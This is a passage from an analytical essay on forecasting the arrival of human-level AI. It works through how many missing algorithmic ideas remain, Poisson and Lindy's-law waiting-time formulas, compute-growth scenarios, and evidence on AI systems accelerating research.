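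This only weakly supports the causal claim, because almost any two quantities that grow exponentially will appear related, and the six series have only 9 to 26 observations each. The exponent of 0.2 describes research organisations in general, and it would be 0.5 for a company that spends as much on computers as on staff. Output growth also doesn't show when a particular idea will arrive.

The formula also assumes that more researchers can always make up for missing compute. It implies that if compute halved, a laboratory would need just 19% more researchers to produce the same output. That is plausible for work that is mostly thinking and small trials, but much less so when an idea can be judged only by an experiment that uses a lot of compute.

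Suppose a company has to test each idea at 1% of the compute of its largest training run, and has enough compute for 100 such tests a year. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and the compute for tests stays the same, the company can run 25 tests the next year and about six the year after. Extra researchers can choose those six more carefully, but the company still lacks the compute to run the other 94. If tests on small models were reliable, however, the company could keep running 100 a year indefinitely.

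The evidence suggests that small tests are only partly reliable. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Other ideas disappoint at small scale but work at large scale, as the earlier example of reasoning models showed, and Epoch AI thinks this is probably also true of training on human ratings. People could have had both ideas when models were smaller, or did have them, but needed larger models to find out whether they would work, which is similar to the history of backpropagation.

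If more compute helps researchers find ideas sooner, algorithms should also have improved faster as compute grew. Ho and colleagues (2024) roughly tested this by comparing algorithmic progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster afterwards in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they had too little data to detect a moderate acceleration.

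Whether more research effort could replace growing compute depends on what economists call the returns to research. If doubling all the research ever done on AI software doubles its efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, they are 2. Epoch AI reports estimates on both sides of 1. It thinks many of them use too slow a rate of algorithmic progress, which makes the returns look too low, but also count gains from using a few existing ideas at larger scales as results of research, which makes the returns look too high. Overall, Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute to limit research quite strongly.

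The strictest version of the causal claim, that ideas arrive only as fast as compute grows, is harder to defend. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. Developers may be able to keep improving data and practice tasks without much larger training runs, although some of those improvements may also depend on scale.

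## Turning the remaining count into dates

A count of missing ideas becomes a date once a forecaster decides how fast researchers will find them. If n ideas are missing and researchers find r of them a year, the average wait is

n / r years.

At one idea a year, three ideas take three years on average and ten take ten. The Median Group's forecast works this way.

### The spread around the average

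Discoveries don't come at regular intervals. The simplest way to allow for this is a Poisson process, in which the next discovery is equally likely at any moment, however recently the last one came. The chance that all n ideas arrive within y years is then

1 − e^(−ry) × [1 + ry + (ry)²/2! + … + (ry)^(n−1)/(n−1)!].

If three ideas remain and they arrive at an average of one a year, the chance that all three arrive within three years is 58%, because the bracket is 1 + 3 + 4.5 = 8.5 and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The table gives the waits in years at one idea a year. At two a year, every wait halves.

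| Ideas missing | Average wait | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 14.2 |

The standard deviation of the wait is √n/r, or 58% of the average wait for three ideas and 32% for ten. If the rate is right, someone who expects many small ideas can be more confident about the date than someone who expects a few big ones.

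The formula assumes that every discovery counts toward the total. That may be wrong if the forecaster has a list of specific ideas and a separate team works on each. Suppose each of three teams succeeds at a rate of one-third of an idea a year. Together they start at one idea a year, but the rate drops as each team finishes. The average waits are 1 year for the first success, 1.5 more for the second and 3 more for the last, or 5.5 years in total. With ten teams at a tenth of an idea a year each, the total is 29 years. In practice researchers move to whatever is still unsolved, so the total is probably between 10 and 29 years.

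### Lindy's law and the next transformer

There have been so few advances as large as the transformer that any estimate of their rate is close to a guess. Scott Alexander suggests a way to forecast without that rate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He is answering people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He accepts for the sake of argument that language models can't reach AGI, but denies that the wait has to be long.

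Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to current models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human ratings in 2022, and reasoning before an answer in 2024. He treats them as branch points in an evolutionary tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's chatbots. LeCun thinks the field may have gone wrong at the transformer but not at deep learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander thinks that on either view, AGI will need one more advance about as big as the transformer or deep learning.

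To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. The transformer is nine years old, so his median wait for the next advance of that size is nine years, and his median for one as large as deep learning is sixteen. He gives a 25% chance that a transformer-sized advance comes within three years and a 25% chance that one the size of deep learning comes within five, which is about how long people who think language models are enough expect to wait for AGI.

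The 25% figures follow from a formula that Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives from ignorance about a constant rate. Suppose transformer-sized advances arrive at a fixed rate of k a year, and every value of k between zero and some maximum K is equally likely. For a given k, the chance of no advance in t years is e^(−kt). The average over all values of k is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which is almost exactly 1/(Kt) once Kt is large. If t years have already passed without an advance, the chance of waiting more than y further years is therefore

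P(wait > y) = [1/(K(t + y))] ÷ [1/(Kt)] = t/(t + y).

The arbitrary maximum K cancels out. With t = 9, the chance of waiting more than three years for the next transformer-sized advance is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance that it comes within three years is 25%, which matches Alexander's figure. The same t gives a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 27 years and a 10% chance that it exceeds 81. With t = 16, the chance of an advance reaches 25% after 5.3 years. The average wait is infinite because very low rates remain possible. Ord shows that this extreme tail eventually disappears if a forecaster is sure that the rate is above some minimum.

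Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least n advances within y years is (y/(t + y))^n. If AGI needs two breakthroughs the size of the transformer, which is the upper end of Hassabis's estimate, the chance of getting both within nine years is 25%, and the median wait is about 22 years.

### Which landmark starts the clock

Lindy's law doesn't say which past advance the missing one will resemble. The next table applies the formula to different landmarks on Alexander's list.

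| The missing idea is about as large as | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| reasoning before an answer (2024) | 2 | 0.7 years | 2 years |
| training on human ratings (2022) | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| the transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

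We can also use elapsed time to estimate the wait for AGI itself. Tom Davidson tried this in a report for Open Philanthropy, starting from Laplace's rule of succession, which is closely related to Ord's formula. After n years without success, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success in the next year. Epoch AI says the approach assumes that we know almost nothing about AI. If the count starts in 1956, when the field got its name, the chance for next year is 1/72, or 1.4%, and the cumulative chance reaches 25% after about 24 years. Davidson found severe problems with this simple version, so he developed other rules and chose between them using common sense and comparisons with other cases.

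An Astral Codex Ten reader also objected that the argument is statistics with a single data point. Another found it strange that the predicted wait gets longer as time passes. Someone applying the law in 2033 would expect to wait another 16 years for a successor to the transformer, even if one arrived in 2034. A third reader replied with the example of a video game player waiting for a rare item. If the player doesn't know how rare it is, each failed attempt is evidence that it is very rare, so the expected wait should grow. The second reader accepted this but pointed out that forecasters do know the intervals between past advances in AI.

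Those intervals should be given some weight. Ord shows that Lindy estimates are well calibrated in the sense that half are too high and half too low. This holds even if someone estimates each person's remaining years as equal to their present age. But that method gives a two-year-old only two more years and an 80-year-old another 80, so a table of actual lifespans gives far better estimates. The astrophysicist Richard Gott used a related rule to predict 95% ranges for how long 44 Broadway plays would run. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within those ranges. But for the transformer, the same rule gives a remaining life of between 12 weeks and 351 years.

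Alexander's list has four advances at least as large as the transformer since about 1950, or one every 19 years. At that constant rate, there is a 25% chance of another within 5.5 years and a 50% chance within 13. If the count starts just after the deep learning breakthrough of 2010, there has been one in 16 years, and those waits fall to 4.6 and 11 years. Three years therefore looks slightly early for a 25% chance, but Alexander's main point, that needing a new paradigm doesn't by itself put AGI decades away, still holds. The constant rate and Lindy's law differ more on long waits, with the chance of waiting more than 44 years at 10% for one advance every 19 years and 17% under Lindy's law.

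Alexander defends Lindy's law itself in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. In his example, a passer-by who learns that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour, but might if it last erupted ten minutes ago. He applies the law to the trend in AI capabilities, which he dates from 2019. His median estimate is that the trend will last seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. He uses the law here to argue that the present trend will probably last, and in the other essay to argue that a new paradigm may come soon. These arguments are compatible only because the law gives such wide ranges.

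### Harder ideas and more researchers

If researchers find the easy ideas first, later ones should take longer. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that research effort is rising and research productivity is falling across many industries, products and firms. In its best-known example, doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as in the early 1970s. If that increase took about 45 years, each researcher's contribution fell by roughly 6% a year.

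Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers over time, which keeps the interval between advances about constant. The chip data support him, because density kept doubling, but that constant rate depended on continual hiring. Suppose AI researchers find one idea a year, hiring stops, and the rate then falls by 6% a year. Three ideas would take 3.3 years, ten would take 15, and the expected total over all future time would be only about 17. This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because ideas presumably get harder to find with each discovery, not simply with each passing year.

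Extra researchers also help less than proportionally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the formula

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β),

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α sets the overall scale. β measures how quickly ideas get harder. With λ = 0.75, which the paper calls conservative, 100 times the effort within one year speeds research up only about 30 times. Doubling the effort speeds it up by 68%, close to the 74% in the formula that Douglas and Verstyuk used.

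Ord's method can handle a changing rate too. If the rate of discovery since 2017 has grown in proportion to the time elapsed, but nobody knows how high it is, the formula becomes

P(wait > y) = (t/(t + y))².

The 25% point for a transformer-sized advance drops from three years to 1.4 years. If the rate has instead fallen with the square root of the time elapsed, the exponent is 1/2 and the 25% point rises to seven years. Alexander calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound because AI has gained researchers unusually fast. That holds only if growth in the number of researchers continues to outweigh the rising difficulty.

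Ideas can also get smaller while the number found each year stays the same. Suppose the first idea is worth 2× and each later one contributes 10% less than the one before, measured in orders of magnitude. The second is then worth 1.87× and the tenth 1.31×. The combined gain never exceeds 2^10, or 1,024×, however many ideas follow. A forecaster who gradually lowers the standard for what counts as an idea could even report that discovery is speeding up. Counting in units of a fixed gain avoids this mistake.

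### From discovery to full use

The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. If a new paradigm also took five years to become useful, one discovered in 2029 would not be useful until 2034. Alexander thinks the next delay will be much shorter because developers spent most of those five years scaling up, and the large computers now exist.

That is probably true of the chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) says that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that already has one saves that time. But a new paradigm would probably also need a long series of improvements, as Greenblatt expects. The final training run takes time too. According to Epoch AI, frontier runs are getting about 1.4 times longer each year and will reach nine months around 2027.

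If the delay is two years, a successor to the transformer will be in full use within five years only if someone finds it within three, which has a 25% chance. With no delay, the chance would be 36%. A forecaster should usually add the delay once, not for every idea, because companies can develop several ideas at once.

Alexander also argues that companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling language models still works. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have, and then continued progress. This weakens his own use of Lindy's law. If the main companies weren't looking for a successor to the transformer, nine years without one is weak evidence of how hard it is to find. His argument also works only if someone has already proposed the right idea. LeCun, Silver and Sutskever have all bet on other approaches, so at least some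 of the search has begun.

### AI systems that do research

AI systems could raise the rate of discovery faster than hiring does. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* looks for signs of this in public records and finds a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The encryption software OpenSSL disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August, and METR could confirm that AI systems had found 18 of those. Mathematics has probably accelerated as well. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions, although METR considers this weak evidence.

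METR found no clear acceleration in progress on more efficient algorithms, which are much closer to the modest ideas in this debate. It examined seven long-running series, including chess software, file compression and a competition to train a small language model, nanoGPT, as fast as possible on fixed hardware. The training time for nanoGPT has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions attributed to AI account for little of that. In a similar competition for image classifiers, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which isn't unusually large for a new record.

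The public record may miss a lot, since companies have good reason to keep new training methods secret. METR quotes two self-reported figures from companies. OpenAI says that its 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process that made text generation over 15% more efficient. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that its AlphaEvolve system had reduced the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. If the 1% figure is accurate, 69 such savings would equal one 2× idea.

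METR's estimate in October 2026 gives more support to the idea of a speed-up. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Globaia's summary, METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3× or 3×, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4×. METR also judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

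Whether the speed-up feeds on itself depends on how much each improvement helps researchers find the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add up two effects of a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency on the rate of further improvement. The direct effect reflects how much harder or easier it has become to find new ideas. The indirect effect arises because better algorithms make AI models more capable, which lets them do more research. If the two effects together raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, progress accelerates even without more researchers or compute.

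The paper calculates that this condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, raises research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents arrived, the estimate has been about 9%, a rough figure based on reported gains among AI engineers. The loop therefore isn't self-sustaining yet, but the effect seems to be getting stronger. The index has been rising by 14 points a year, so 9% a point would more than triple research productivity annually. That seems high compared with METR's estimate of the overall pace. Engineers may overestimate how much the tools help, or harder problems and a shortage of compute for experiments may offset much of the gain.

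### One full estimate

A full estimate needs a gap, a growth rate for compute and a size for each idea. Assume that human-level AI needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's best systems have. The six is an assumption, not a measurement. If training compute grows 5× a year for five years, it covers

5 × log10(5) = 3.5 orders of magnitude.

That leaves 2.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 320. Since 2^8 is 256, this takes a little over eight ideas that each give a 2× gain. If the gains overlap as much as they did in the small-model ablations, it takes about 12 ideas.

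Cotra's biological anchors offer a rough check on the gap. Her medium-horizon estimate was 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 7.8 orders of magnitude less. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, they have closed 2.9 of those orders of magnitude, leaving 4.9. Six is therefore a reasonable round number if her medium-horizon anchor is reasonable, but the same calculation gives 2.4 for her short-horizon anchor and 11.4 for her evolution anchor.

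The growth rate matches Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, which show frontier training compute growing 5× a year since 2020. An earlier summary gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. But another five years at this rate would multiply training compute by 3,125. Training costs are rising 3.5× a year, so a run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $525 billion at the end. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5× a year, or 98-fold over five years. Unless runs became much longer, a single run would need a share of new chips about 32 times as large as today's. Epoch AI expects the top companies' share of all AI compute to rise for a few years, after which their compute growth may slow to the pace of chip production.

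To get a date, the forecaster also needs to know how fast the ideas arrive. A threefold algorithmic gain each year, the rate Alexander used to correct Cotra's forecast, equals about 1.6 ideas of 2× a year. The 700-fold gain on nanoGPT works out at about 1.35 a year. At the higher rate, the time needed to close the gap is

6 / (log10(5) + log10(3)) = 6 / 1.176 = 5.1 years,

which would be around the end of 2031.

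The overlap between ideas raises the count from 8 to 12 but doesn't change this date, because the threefold rate describes whole systems and so already includes any overlap. Dividing 12 ideas by 1.6 a year would give nearly eight years, but that counts the overlap twice.

### Changing the inputs

Each row below changes one assumption. Ideas are worth 2× unless the row gives another size, and the last column uses the formula for 5.1 years.

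| Assumption | Ideas needed after five years of compute growth | Same, with overlap | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 8 | 12 | 5.1 |
| Gap of 4 orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Gap of 8 orders of magnitude | 15 | 22 | 6.8 |
| Compute grows 6× a year | 7 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Compute grows 4× a year | 10 | 15 | 5.6 |
| Compute grows 2.5× a year, like chip sales | 13 | 20 | 6.9 |
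| Compute grows 1.49× a year, from better chips alone | 17 | 25 | 9.2 |
| Each idea is worth 1.2× | 32 | 47 | 5.1 |
| Each idea is worth 10× | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Algorithms improve 1.6× a year | 8 | 12 | 6.6 |
| Algorithms improve 9× a year | 8 | 12 | 3.6 |

The size of each idea affects the count more than anything else does, but it doesn't affect the date as long as the yearly algorithmic gain stays the same. If the ideas start at 2× and each contributes 10% less than the one before, the count rises from 8 to 17. If each contributes 15% less, the ideas can never supply the missing 2.5 orders of magnitude, and compute would have to grow for longer.

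The date depends most on the size of the gap, which is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Cotra's anchors, from short horizon to evolution, imply waits of 2.1 to 9.7 years. Growth in compute has the next largest effect. If compute grows 5× a year for two years and 2.5× a year after that, the gap closes in 6.2 years instead of 5.1. Slower growth in compute could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for experiments. If compute grows 2.5× a year from the start and algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, the wait is about nine years.

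Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress, from 3× to 9× a year, makes the date about a year and a half earlier. The timing of individual ideas matters less. If they arrive as a Poisson process, the standard deviation of the date is only about nine months, because compute keeps growing while researchers wait. A late 2× idea delays the date by about five months, which is how long compute takes to double when it grows 5× a year.

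### One missing enabling idea

All these calculations assume that compute can replace any missing idea. If one of them is an enabling idea, human-level AI requires both the compute and the idea. Suppose the missing idea is as large as the transformer and Lindy's law applies. When the gap in effective compute closes after 5.1 years, there is still a 64% chance (9/14.1) that nobody has found the idea. The median wait becomes nine years, with a 25% chance of more than 27. Raising the growth of compute from 5× to 6× a year doesn't change this median unless the extra compute helps someone find the idea.

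A forecaster who isn't sure that such an idea is missing can combine the two cases. With a 30% chance that one is missing, and everything else as in the original estimate, the chance of human-level AI within 5.1 years is

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 81%.

The median stays at 5.1 years unless the chance of a missing enabling idea is above 78%. But the chance of waiting more than 27 years rises from almost zero in the original estimate to 7.5% in the combined one.

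Even these figures assume the wait began with the transformer. If researchers had already spent 40 years failing to solve the particular problem, Lindy's law would give a 25% chance of success within 13 years and an 11% chance by the time the compute gap closed.
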